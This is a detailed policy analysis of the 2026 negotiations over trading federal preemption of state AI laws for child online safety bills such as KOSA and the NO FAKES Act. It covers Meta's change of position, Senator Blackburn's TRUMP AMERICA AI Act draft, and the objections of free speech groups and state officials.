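Some supporters of preemption disliked the strategy altogether. Ash Johnson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants Congress to override state AI laws, argued that tying preemption to unfinished bills on children and digital replicas "could sabotage the ongoing debate" on each subject, Biometric Update reported. Johnson said the child safety and replica bills had flaws that would hinder innovation, and that Congress should pass preemption by itself and keep working on the rest. Republicans, however, had been trying to pass preemption by itself for a year without success.

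### What each company stood to gain or lose

Apple, Meta, Google and xAI, the companies reportedly at the White House on 8 June, had all expressed an interest in preempting state laws on AI and other technologies, according to Politico. The federal online safety laws proposed in exchange would not burden them all equally.

| Company | KOSA | App Store Accountability Act | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
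| Meta | Opposed until June 2026 | Supports | Fewer state laws; age checks move to the app stores | A duty of care on Facebook and Instagram |
| Apple | Supports | Opposes | Fewer state laws | Age checks in its app store |
| Google | Not reported | Opposes | Fewer state laws on AI and on YouTube | Age checks in its app store and a duty of care on YouTube |
| xAI | Not reported, but X supports it | Not reported | Fewer state chatbot laws | Depends on whether the package covered chatbots |

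Meta had the most to gain. It had long argued that app stores should verify users' ages, and Lee's bill would require Apple and Google to do so. Benzinga's *Why Did Meta Change Its Mind*, which summarizes a Politico report of 16 June, attributes Meta's change of position on KOSA to this bill and the preemption of state AI laws.

Meta also wanted protection from lawsuits. It faced thousands over harm to young users, and had lost the first to reach trial alongside YouTube, with combined damages of $6 million. Reuters, which had seen the proposed wording, reported that Meta had offered to drop its opposition to KOSA in exchange for a clause making online companies "immune from suit or liability under state law" for claims about the safety or privacy of minors online. Its account of the exchange came from a single anonymous source. Meta's spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, denied that the clause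 was blanket immunity or would extinguish existing suits, and said it would set uniform national standards. Julia Duncan of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, said the clause would end every case pending when the law took effect. Blackburn's office told Reuters it had not seen the language and "would never consider it".

Otway's argument has some merit, because jury verdicts under state law can push companies toward different standards in different states. The Supreme Court accepted a version of that concern in the Honda airbag case. But the wording covered far more than conflicts. It would have blocked a state claim even if the conduct also broke the federal rule, so on this point Meta was asking for less liability as well as uniformity.

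For Apple and Google, the trade meant accepting a bill they had fought. They objected to its age verification mandate on privacy grounds, and the mandate would also give them a job that Meta wanted to be rid of. Apple did not object to KOSA, however. Google was in a worse position than Apple or Meta because it runs both an app store and YouTube, so it could have duties under both bills. In return, Google and Meta would get relief from state laws on their AI products.

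The reporting contains the least information about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI has no app store, so Lee's main requirement would not affect it as it would Apple. Its chatbot, Grok, would presumably benefit if Congress displaced state chatbot laws, unless the advocates succeeded in adding the GUARD Act, which would replace them with federal rules.

### New duties in exchange for uniformity

Meta's reversal suggests that preemption could win over a company that had helped to defeat KOSA in 2024. It is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because other companies had already backed the bill. Fight for the Future, which opposes KOSA, listed Microsoft, Apple, X, Snap and Pinterest as supporters in a statement quoted by The Nexus of Privacy.

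But those five supported KOSA before the June talks, so the offer of preemption cannot explain their support. Only Meta is known to have changed its position when the offer appeared, and it stood to gain both preemption and an app store bill that shifted duties to its competitors Apple and Google. Meta's conduct shows that one company would accept a duty of care if it got enough in return, but it is weak evidence that Apple or Google would accept the app store bill in exchange for uniform rules alone. Neither announced that it would. One tech lobbyist familiar with the White House meetings told Politico the package came "as a surprise", given the industry's concerns about the bills in it. In September, Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026) reported that the technology industry still largely opposed a duty of care.

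The settlement in that headline came on 26 August, when Meta settled with state attorneys general over claims that Facebook and Instagram harmed children. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and, for ten years, to verify ages, offer minors a feed that is not personalized, and limit teenagers to two hours a day by default. It accepted these terms without any preemption of state AI laws, though it also avoided a duty of care. States could therefore win substantial concessions from a company through their own courts, which weakens the claim that Congress had to preempt state laws to obtain them.

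Meta said it would still have preferred a statute. A law "can immediately bind all of our competitors to the same rules", a company official told reporters, according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026). Meta wanted the same rules for every company, whereas the White House had argued for the same rules in every state. Congress could give Meta what it wanted with a federal floor that left stronger state laws in place. Josh Golin of the child advocacy group Fairplay said Meta would accept a duty of care as long as it got its "pound of flesh".

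## Marsha Blackburn's position: federal protections first, then preemption

In the summer of 2025, Blackburn helped stop Congress from suspending state AI laws. By June 2026, she was negotiating a bill that would override some of them. She had opposed preemption without federal protections, and the White House was now discussing protections. But she does seem to have become willing to give up more state law. As late as April 2026, her own draft bill would have let states pass stronger child safety laws than the federal one, whereas the plan her office described in June might not have.

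### The agreement with Cruz and its collapse

After the 2025 vote, Axios reported that Blackburn had two main reasons for opposing the moratorium, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. She supported Tennessee's own AI laws, including the ELVIS Act of 2024, a law against imitating people's voices with AI. She had also spent years trying to get Congress to pass online safety laws for children. The moratorium endangered Tennessee's laws without advancing the federal ones she wanted.

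On 29 June 2025, two days before the vote, she reached a compromise with Cruz that addressed both of her concerns, at least on paper. Axios reported that the moratorium would last five years instead of ten, with exceptions for state laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and likenesses.

To use the exceptions, a state would have had to prove that its law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. If a state required chatbot companies to check their users' ages, for example, the law would have qualified as a child safety measure, but a company could have argued that the checks were too expensive, and the state would have had to show otherwise. Nearly any rule that changes what a company does is a burden on it, so courts would have had to decide what "undue" meant one law at a time, and the laws that required the most of companies would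 have been the most likely to lose their exception.

The agreement lasted about a day. Critics attacked the burden test, and Blackburn withdrew, calling the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." Her spokesperson said she now supported removing the provision from the budget bill altogether. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Blackburn's withdrawal from the deal hurt her own bill, KOSA, at least for a while. Cruz's Commerce Committee handles the bill, and Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that her withdrawal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for it. Almost a year later, Zweifel-Keegan thought relations between Blackburn and Cruz were still strained, but by then Cruz had publicly reaffirmed his support for KOSA and promised that the Senate would pass it again.

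### The condition she set in 2025

When she withdrew, Blackburn also said that "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework".

Blackburn's argument was about the order in which Congress should act, not that regulating AI belongs to the states. She described the federal laws she wanted as preemptive, so she already expected them to displace some state law. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) similarly described her position in March 2026 as criticism of plans by Cruz and others to limit state regulation "without a federal law." Offering preemption in exchange for KOSA was consistent with that position.

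The package fell short of Blackburn's 2025 condition in one respect. She had asked for a privacy framework as well as KOSA, but her office listed no general privacy law among the measures under negotiation in June 2026, and KOSA would protect only minors' data. She had introduced the two laws with the word "like", so she may have meant them only as examples, but privacy is a large subject to leave out, and several states have their own privacy laws.

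### The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

Blackburn then began drafting the federal law herself. Her office published an outline in December 2025, in *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and a 291-page discussion draft on 18 March 2026. The draft's formal title, whose initials spell TRUMP AMERICA AI, begins *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence* and refers to ending "Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

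The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), called it the most comprehensive federal AI legislation proposed in the United States to date. It has 17 titles, many of them taken from bills that Blackburn or other senators had already written. Her office's announcement, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sorts most of them under what she calls the "4 Cs":

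- For children, the draft contains the Senate's KOSA and the GUARD Act. The GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions and fine companies up to $100,000 per offense over chatbots that solicit minors for sexually explicit conduct or encourage suicide. The draft would also repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.
- For creators, it contains the NO FAKES Act and a rule that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not "fair use", the exception in copyright law that allows some unlicensed copying. Copyright owners could also use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had trained a model on their work.
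- For conservatives, it would require yearly outside audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias, and let federal agencies buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and neutrality.
- For communities, it would make certain companies report every quarter on jobs lost or gained because of AI, and push data center owners into agreements that protect households from higher electricity prices.

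Several provisions would affect AI developers far more than those labels suggest. Title I would give every chatbot developer a duty of care toward its users, including adults. Developers would have to take reasonable care to prevent reasonably foreseeable harms that the chatbot's design helped cause. The Federal Trade Commission would write minimum safeguards, and both the commission and state attorneys general could sue. Title VII would let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general, and private individuals sue developers over defective AI products. The harms it covers range from death to financial loss and damage to reputation.

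Title VI would create a Department of Energy program to test advanced AI, and developers could not deploy an advanced system until they had complied with the program. In *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, said the government could demand a company's code, its training data and the weights of its models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. She said no American regulator had ever made such a demand a condition of doing business, even in defense or pharmaceuticals.

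Blackburn's draft contained much more regulation than the White House wanted. In its framework, the White House opposed open-ended liability and asked Congress to let the courts decide whether training on copyrighted work is legal, though it said it believed such training was. The draft took the opposite position on both questions. Yet according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026), she had worked on it with the White House. In an April interview with Mitchell (2026), in *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump’s Federal AI Guidebook*, she said Trump had specifically asked her to write it. If her account of that private conversation is accurate, Trump requested a bill but had not agreed to the contents of her draft.

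Calli Schroder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, thought the draft suffered from an attempt to please both the president and people worried about AI's harms. That attempt would explain why the bill, which is named after Trump, differs from his framework on so many points.

### How much state law the draft would have displaced

The March draft promised to end interstate chaos but would have displaced little state law. Section 1701 is titled "Preemption", but its summary in the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Blackburn's office mentions only a savings clause, under which the act would not preempt "any generally applicable law that may address artificial intelligence."

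Some titles have their own preemption clauses, and the most important here is the one attached to KOSA. *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, a comparison of the two proposals by the law firm Steptoe, explains that state child safety laws would give way only where they directly conflicted with the federal standard, and that states could still protect minors more strongly. The federal standard would therefore be a floor. Ariel Fox Johnson, a privacy lawyer, suggested to Duball that lawmakers may have seen how hard it would be to impose a ceiling when the states had passed so many laws for children and Congress so few.

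Leong concluded that state rules on bias audits, automated decisions and transparency would probably survive, and that companies in Colorado, Illinois and New York should expect to keep following them. She is probably right, but Section 1701 is a weak basis for her conclusion because the savings clause might not cover a state law specific to AI hiring tools. Falling outside that clause would not by itself void the law, however. To strike it down, a court would still need another preemption clause that covered it or a conflict with a federal rule.

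The December 2025 version of the *Section-by-Section* would have required large frontier developers to write plans for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In exchange, it would have barred states from regulating how those developers manage catastrophic risk. The March summary omits both the federal duties and the preemption. Blackburn's office did not explain the change, but omitting both fits her rule that one should not come without the other.

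She was also reluctant to advertise preemption, even while calling for "one federal rulebook". An April press release from her office, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), credits her draft with addressing "the six key objectives" of the White House framework. The framework has seven parts, and her list leaves out preemption.

Under the subject-matter preemption Blackburn's office described in June, including KOSA in the package might prevent states from giving minors stronger protection on social media, which the March draft would have allowed. In April, Mitchell had described Blackburn's approach as a floor and the White House's as a ceiling, but the June plan sounded much more like a ceiling.

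This is the best evidence that her position changed, but it depends on a spokesperson's short description of an unpublished clause. The same spokesperson said the package would not preempt all child safety laws, and the negotiators might have kept KOSA's own clause in it. If they did not, Blackburn had given up a position that some House Republicans shared. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, who works on online safety for children, told Mitchell in April that she too would "prefer to see a floor rather than a ceiling".

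### What was missing by June

Blackburn told Mitchell that she expected "additions and subtractions" to her draft, but she would not compromise on the Senate version of KOSA or the GUARD Act. She objected that the House version of KOSA lacked both product safety standards and the duty of care. She argued that online services were the only industry in the country without safety requirements at the design stage.

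Her office's list in June was much shorter than the March draft:

| Subject | March 2026 draft | Her office's list in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minors on online platforms | Senate KOSA, with a duty of care | Included |
| Voice and likeness | NO FAKES Act | Included |
| Age checks | Mandatory for chatbots; a study of age verification under KOSA | "Age verification requirements" |
| Minors and chatbots | GUARD Act | Not mentioned |
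| Harm from AI products | Duty of care for chatbot developers; right to sue | Not mentioned |
| Platform immunity | Repeal of Section 230 | Not mentioned |
| Copyright and AI training | Unlicensed training is not fair use | Not mentioned |
| Political bias | Yearly audits; limits on federal purchases | Not mentioned |
| Advanced AI | Mandatory federal testing program | Not mentioned |
| Jobs and electricity | Company reports; data center agreements | Not mentioned |

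A brief statement to reporters may not list everything in a bill, so a subject missing from the last column may still have been under discussion. But the GUARD Act probably was not in the package yet, because conservative family groups were still lobbying to add it in mid-June. Blackburn's known statements from that month do not show whether she was willing to accept a deal without the bill, which was one of her red lines, or expected to restore it before negotiations ended.

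The package was shorter than Blackburn's March draft but may have gone further on age checks. The draft's KOSA section would only have ordered a study of age verification, and its mandatory checks applied to chatbots. The app store bill that White House officials discussed with advocates would require app stores and app developers to verify ages too.

The missing copyright title mattered most to the music industry, which has deep roots in Blackburn's state of Tennessee. The draft's supporters in April included the Nashville Songwriters Association International, the National Music Publishers' Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and BMI, which licenses music on behalf of songwriters. Most of them praised its treatment of copyright. David Israelite, who heads the publishers' association, said it would protect songwriters from "fake fair use arguments". In June the industry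 could still hope for the NO FAKES Act, but not for a rule against training AI on recordings without a license. The copyright title was always going to be hard to keep because the White House had asked Congress to stay out of the fair use dispute.

AI safety groups were in a similar position. Encode AI, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the March draft, and the Alliance singled out its provisions on evaluating models. The June list included no testing program, so Blackburn could not assume that these groups would also support the package.

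### The campaign for governor

Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee throughout the talks. Some accounts in June said she was leaving Congress, while Zweifel-Keegan pointed out that her Senate term ran until 2031. The two claims are compatible because she had won a second six-year term in November 2024 and could have returned to it if she had lost the governor's race.

Blackburn won the Republican primary for governor on 6 August 2026 with 43.4% of the vote, against 32.9% for Representative John Rose and 23.4% for Monty Fritts, a state legislator. In the general election on 3 November, she beat the Democrat Jerri Green by 45.5% to 43%, and an independent took 9.3%. *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit* (Skinner, 2026) reports both results. The general election was the closest race for governor in 130 years, according to *Tennessee elects first female governor* (Davis, 2026).

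Blackburn must resign from the Senate before she can take office as governor, as Associated Press' *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026) noted. Rau (2026), in *Sen. Marsha Blackburn could appoint her own replacement in the Senate*, reported that she meant to stay until her swearing-in and then name her own successor. Motycka, in *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn’s Senate Replacement*, puts her resignation moments before her inauguration on 16 January 2027. Her appointee would serve until an election in November 2028, and voters would fill the seat for a full term in 2030. On that schedule, Blackburn would remain a senator for the rest of the Congress elected in 2024 and about the first two weeks of the next one.

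### Whether ambition explains the change

Blackburn may well have taken up the talks partly to help her campaign. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in June that a legislative victory would be "a boon back home", as would an endorsement from Trump, who had so far refused to choose between her and Rose. She had named her bill after him and presented it as a way to put his agenda into law. Negotiating with his White House two months before the primary was an obvious way to stay close to him.

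The timing is weaker evidence than it appears, because her fight against the moratorium took place during the same campaign, or just before its official start. McCall (2026), in the Tennessee Lookout article *Blackburn advances to general election, first woman to win party nomination*, traces rumors of her run to soon after the November 2024 election. She announced it in August 2025, a month after the Senate vote. Ambition could therefore explain both her defense of Tennessee's laws in 2025 and her work with the White House in 2026. Opposing the moratorium also did not require much courage toward Trump, who, Axios noted, had never said anything specific about it.

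AI and child safety do not seem to have been central to her pitch to voters either. Her first ad, released in June, showed her crushing fortune cookies to demonstrate her toughness on China. In *Blackburn pivots to affordability after surviving blue wave as Tennessee governor-elect* (2026), Bacallao calls it the best-known ad of her campaign.

Her demands are more telling. She had pursued KOSA through several Congresses, and the Senate passed it in July 2024, before she had a campaign it could help. The exceptions she negotiated with Cruz, her March draft and the June package all include protections for children and for people's likenesses. When the House approved the KIDS Act less than six weeks before her primary, she could have claimed some credit for a child safety bill that was already moving, but she attacked it as too weak.

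Ambition better explains what she seems to have given up. By June her office's list omitted the parts of her draft that the White House liked least, on copyright and developers' liability, and the floor for state child safety laws was in doubt. A candidate who wanted the president's favor might well have made those concessions. But she and the White House were also furthest apart on these points, and any senator who needed the president's support for the duty of care would have had to concede something.

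## The free speech groups' case against the trade

Blackburn saw KOSA and the NO FAKES Act as protections that Congress owed the public before it displaced any state law, but free speech groups saw them as a drawback of the deal. "Taken together, these bills would fundamentally change the internet as we know it," the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) warned in a statement quoted by Futurism and The Next Web. According to The Next Web, FIRE feared that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could use KOSA to penalize platforms over lawful speech, and that mandatory age checks would make it very hard to stay anonymous online.

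Neither article explains how the bills' effects would combine. FIRE had published more of its reasoning in 2024, when the Senate was about to vote on an earlier version of KOSA. In *The Kids Online Safety Act gives government ‘dangerous powers’ over Americans’ expression*, it objected that the bill treated speech as "a hazardous product", let the FTC define how social media platforms could operate, and threatened the right to speak anonymously.

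The Next Web calls FIRE "a Koch-funded conservative organisation", and Futurism also mentions money from the billionaire Charles Koch. FIRE's lawyer John Coleman called the group non-partisan in testimony to Kentucky legislators, published in *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech* (Coleman, 2026). FIRE could be both Koch-funded and non-partisan, so its record is a better guide to its politics than its funding, and "conservative" describes that record poorly. FIRE opposed KOSA in 2024, when a Democratic president's appointees ran the FTC, and opposed it again under Trump. In a May article for RealClearPolitics, Coleman (2026) criticized Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, for an AI package that would in effect make adults identify themselves before using a chatbot. FIRE has also cited with approval a court ruling against California's law on election deepfakes.

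### Groups that wanted preemption at a lower price

Some of the harshest criticism of the package came from organizations that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. One was the James Madison Institute, which had estimated what strict AI rules would cost Florida. In *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, Loesel (2026), a policy analyst at the institute, told the administration to "walk away", arguing that the deal would do real and immediate harm to Americans' free expression in exchange for "a narrow, still undefined preemption of state AI laws".

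R Street, another free-market think tank, called the package "a bad deal" for companies, the public and policymakers. It feared "Swiss cheese" preemption that would leave all existing state regulations in place and add federal mandates. That was an overstatement, since even the narrow plan Blackburn's office described would have displaced some state law, and the five points the White House reportedly gave advocates would have displaced a lot of it. But most of those laws concerned children's use of social media. If R Street was worried about broad state regulation of AI itself, it was right that the package would probably leave much of that regulation in place.

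On 17 June, the same day as Loesel's article, a coalition wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee to oppose tying a federal AI proposal to KOSA and the App Store Accountability Act. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which led the coalition, called both bills unconstitutional in *Coalition Warns KOSA and ASAA Would Endanger Privacy and Enable Censorship* (2026). Its president, David Williams, had signed a January letter on federal preemption from Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market advocacy group. So had Adam Thierer of R Street and Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade association. These critics had campaigned for preemption for months, so they are hard to dismiss as defenders of state regulation.

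Biometric Update had reported criticism of the strategy from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), but ITIF only partly belongs with the free speech groups. ITIF's *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) called the Senate's removal of the 2025 moratorium "a mistake" and said existing laws were flexible enough to govern AI. The statement was about innovation and did not mention free speech, so a version of the bills that cost companies less might have satisfied ITIF and still failed FIRE's test.

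### Groups that also wanted state laws kept

Fight for the Future opposed both parts of the June package, which would have combined the Senate's duty of care with preemption. When Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA, the group's director, Evan Greer, argued in Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026) that large technology companies want laws like KOSA because they can go on harvesting users' data under them. In Fight for the Future's earlier *Statement* (2025), its lawyer Matt Lane welcomed some changes that House members had made to their version of KOSA, but said the group was "strongly against preemption when it comes to defending human rights".

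The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) took similar positions on two other bills. In a June letter, the ACLU (2026) opposed the House's KIDS Act as a threat to privacy and protected speech. When Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, the ACLU warned that the bill would stop states from enforcing protections, including privacy rules and antidiscrimination requirements. Neither statement addressed Blackburn's package, which would have preempted different state laws than the Obernolte-Trahan draft.

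Several other well-known critics also confined themselves to particular bills:

- The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, attacked the Senate version of KOSA in 2025, the House's KIDS Act in June 2026, and Senate KOSA again that August. On the last occasion, Mullin (2026), in *The Senate Should Reject KOSA's Privacy Risks*, warned that the bill would push companies to collect more data about everyone.
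- The Center for Democracy and Technology objected to age checks in the House bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*. In August it wrote to senators about their own bills. Common Dreams (2026) quoted the center as supporting limits on how companies use young people's data, but not restrictions on lawful content.
- The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticized Senate KOSA and the SCREEN Act in August, mostly over the loss of anonymity.

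FIRE sides with neither the supporters nor the opponents of preemption. It has opposed many state AI bills, including ones that would require developers to label or add disclaimers to lawful AI-generated material, which it considers compelled speech. But it holds Congress to the same constitutional limits as the states. Coleman wrote that the Constitution does not permit "any government" to respond to AI by broadly restricting protected expression. If Congress replaced a state's chatbot law with the GUARD Act, FIRE would see the same problem extended to the whole country.

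| Group | What it commented on | View of preempting state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| James Madison Institute | The June package | In favor, but not at this price |
| R Street | The June package | In favor of some preemption |
| ITIF | The June package | In favor, in a separate bill |
| Taxpayers Protection Alliance | Tying a federal AI proposal to KOSA and the app store bill | In favor |
| Fight for the Future | The June package; KOSA | Against |
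| ACLU | The KIDS Act; the Great American AI Act | Against the House draft's version |
| FIRE | The June package; KOSA | Opposes many state AI laws, and federal copies of them |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Senate KOSA; the KIDS Act | Not the subject of these comments |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | The KIDS Act; Senate child safety bills | Not the subject of these comments |

These groups could all urge a vote against the June package, but they could not easily have agreed on a better one, because R Street's complaint suggested that it wanted broader preemption, while Fight for the Future wanted no preemption at all.

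### How the bills might make each other worse

No single group made the whole argument against the package, but between them they argued that each bill would make platforms more cautious about lawful speech or make that speech harder to reach. The bills would compound one another's effects, and the damage would outlast whatever the country gained from preemption. They also argued that whichever party controlled the FTC would gain influence over what people could say online.

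A platform earns almost nothing from any one post, but a lawsuit over it could be expensive, so the platform has good reason to remove anything doubtful. Loesel expected the duty of care to make platforms suppress or demote lawful posts, and the NO FAKES Act's takedown rules to make them "delete first and ask questions later". This reasoning applies less to the app store bill, which would make people prove their age before they could download an app to read a post, but would not make the post riskier to host.

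KOSA's supporters answer that the duty of care governs the design of a service, and that the bill bars lawsuits over "the viewpoint of users". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025) called that safeguard "a smokescreen" because platforms would still have to prevent a long list of harms, including depression and bullying, that people discuss in lawful posts. On digital replicas, supporters could point to the exceptions in the White House's March framework. Critics could test this part of their argument against published bills, but R Street based its criticism of KOSA on the version the Senate passed in 2024, and Blackburn's negotiators could have changed any of the texts.

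The claim that the bills would compound is harder to check. EFF (2026) made the clearest argument for it, about the KIDS Act. That bill says its KOSA section does not require age verification, but EFF thought a company facing several overlapping rules would check everyone's age to be safe. The ACLU's letter explains how this could happen. In the House bill, a platform has duties toward users it "knows or should have known" are minors. If a 15-year-old claims to be 19, a court might decide years later that the platform should have known the user was a minor, and the platform can avoid that risk only by checking ages in advance.

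This interaction might have worked differently in the June package. A developer that had verified ages under Lee's bill could no longer claim not to know which users were minors, so any federal duties toward minors would be harder to escape. But the developer would also have less reason to treat adults as possible teenagers, so adults who had proved their age might face fewer restrictions. Loesel criticized this sort of arrangement, arguing that moving age checks to the app store "simply relocates where the harms occur".

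Preemption could also have removed some restrictions on speech, though critics of the package did not count this in its favor. The White House's five points would have preempted state laws on parental consent and age verification for social media, many of which free speech groups oppose. The benefit might have been modest. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026) reported that courts often strike down these state laws anyway, and a federal replacement would apply in every state, including those that had never passed such a law.

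The bills would plausibly have reinforced one another, at least for minors and for people unwilling to show identification. FIRE's prediction of a fundamentally different internet is a stronger claim, and FIRE made it about a package whose text nobody outside the negotiations had read.

### Whether the harm would outlast the gain

Loesel's comparison with a Pyrrhic victory, in which the winner loses more than it gains, depends on the value of the preemption, the part of the package the public knew least about. A time limit like the one in the House draft would have meant exchanging permanent federal duties for temporary relief, but no reliable report gave an end date for Blackburn's preemption. Loesel relied instead on the preemption being narrow, which at least matched the description from Blackburn's office.

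R Street's prediction of "protracted litigation" weakens the comparison. A court that finds part of a law unconstitutional usually leaves the rest in force if the rest can operate alone, so it could strike down the duty of care and keep the preemption clause. Companies might spend years changing their services while the case was pending, but afterward they would have the preemption without the duty. The lasting loss would fall on families who had given up state protections for federal ones. Congress could prevent this with a clause ending the preemption if courts struck down the federal protections, but no such clause was public.

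The administration also had a way to weaken state laws without making this trade. In April, xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and a court fully blocked enforcement three days later. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the free-market group TechFreedom, described the case in his June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation but did not think lawsuits were enough, since each deals with only one law and the department had depended on a private company to start this one. He concluded that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

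That conclusion helps the supporters of a trade, though Jung was not endorsing this one. Someone can accept that preemption requires concessions and still reject KOSA as one of them. In August, a colleague of Jung's warned that KOSA would violate the First Amendment, according to TechFreedom's *Why Section 230 Protects Algorithms*.

### Who would control the Federal Trade Commission

The concern about the FTC has the widest political appeal, because each side can imagine its opponents in charge of the agency. Loesel pointed out that KOSA does not define which design features cause anxiety or compulsive use, and he feared that the FTC would fill the gap by acting against speech the government disliked. Fight for the Future (2026), on behalf of a coalition of dozens of LGBTQ+, human rights and civil liberties groups, warned in August that the bill would let the Trump administration "censor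 lifesaving resources". According to the group, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat known for his work on children's privacy, raised the same concerns.

Republicans who trusted Trump's FTC also had reason to hesitate, because a later Democratic president would inherit its powers. That should have mattered to Blackburn, who had made censorship of conservatives one of the four subjects of her AI bill.

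Supporters can again point to the clause on users' viewpoints. If the FTC punished a platform for hosting disfavored opinions, the agency would violate both KOSA and the Constitution, and a court could stop it. But a company might change its policies just to avoid an investigation, leaving no ruling to appeal. Trump's December order gives the critics some support, since it enlisted the FTC in a dispute with the states over what AI systems say. But Jung noted in late June that the commission was more than two months late with the policy statement the order required, which suggests the White House could not always count on it to act quickly.

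The FTC would gain the same leverage if Congress passed KOSA by itself, so this argument, unlike the one about a Pyrrhic victory, does not depend on the missing preemption clause.

### Putting the subjects in one bill

The groups also objected to combining these measures at all. Loesel thought bills able to "stand on their own merits" should get separate votes. Under a combined bill, a senator who wanted a national AI standard but thought the replica bill endangered satire would have to accept both or reject both. ITIF, by contrast, worried that unresolved disputes over children and deepfakes would stall preemption.

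Supporters of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's approach thought a combined bill was the way to win a majority. In April, her office quoted the Alliance for a Better Future, which said her much longer draft could "command the broad coalition a national standard requires". This was a reasonable answer to ITIF, since preemption had already failed alone, but a weaker one to Loesel. The Senate had already passed KOSA without preemption, so the child safety side needed the combined bill much less than the White House did, at least in that chamber.

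Loesel and R Street also questioned whether Congress needed to act on child safety at all, because Apple, Google, Meta and others already offered parental controls. Blackburn and Blumenthal rejected that view when the House dropped the duty of care, saying the decision would maintain a status quo that "leaves parents to pick up the pieces", according to Blackburn's office. A change in procedure could not have resolved that disagreement. When the Senate Commerce Committee took up KOSA and other child safety bills individually in August, EFF said it appreciated the chance to consider them separately, but it opposed every one.

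## The case for keeping state laws: governors, child safety groups and Democrats

Free speech groups objected mainly to what the package would add to federal law. Other critics, including a Republican governor, conservative family groups, parents whose children had died, and Democrats in Congress, objected to its preemption of state AI laws. State attorneys general and legislators made the same argument against other bills. Some of these critics opposed any preemption, while others would accept it if Congress provided enough protection in return.

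### Republicans in the states

Florida Governor Ron DeSantis responded on 11 June to Politico's report of the White House meetings. The Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026) quotes him as writing that preemption without "a sensible federal framework is just an amnesty for Big Tech."

That wording leaves room for a deal. Blackburn had also said that federal rules should come first, and she could have replied that KOSA and the NO FAKES Act were the framework. But DeSantis's own proposal, which he called an AI Bill of Rights, included parental control over children's use of companion chatbots and a requirement that companies tell customers when they were talking to AI. The list from Blackburn's office contained neither provision.

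DeSantis could not persuade his own legislature. In April he was trying to push the bill through for the second time in two months, according to *Florida's 'AI Bill of Rights'* (Caputo, 2026), but the Florida House would not take it up. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that the House's Republican speaker, Daniel Perez, said Trump had made it clear that Washington should be in charge, and that DeSantis answered that Washington was not acting. The governor was therefore defending a power that his state had just declined to use. This makes Florida a poor example of state initiative, but it has no bearing on who should have the power.

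Other Republicans had complained earlier in the year. *GOP state lawmakers urge White House to halt efforts* (2026) reported that more than 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump in March that state AI laws were "fully consistent with conservative principles". They were responding to White House pressure on Utah to drop an AI bill. A month later, a Republican legislator complained to Axios about "unelected bureaucrats" interfering in state business, according to *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026). Both complaints were about pressure from the executive branch, so a Republican who objected to it might still have accepted a statute passed by elected members of Congress.

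### Why states might do better than Congress

The first argument for state power is that states can act faster than Congress. The Senate first passed KOSA in 2024, but it was still not law two years later. In 2026 alone, Levy reported, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon were among the states that passed laws on how chatbots interact with people, especially children. Individual states can be as slow as Congress, as Florida was, but a new idea can be tried as soon as one state passes it.

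States and Congress can also borrow from existing state laws. Illinois legislators took elements of the California and New York laws on frontier AI and added a requirement that developers hire an independent auditor. Trahan's House draft borrowed from all three states.

States can also scale back their own AI laws. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination with a narrower one, which mainly requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) thought the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Whether or not the change was an improvement, Colorado made it within two years and without needing other states to agree.

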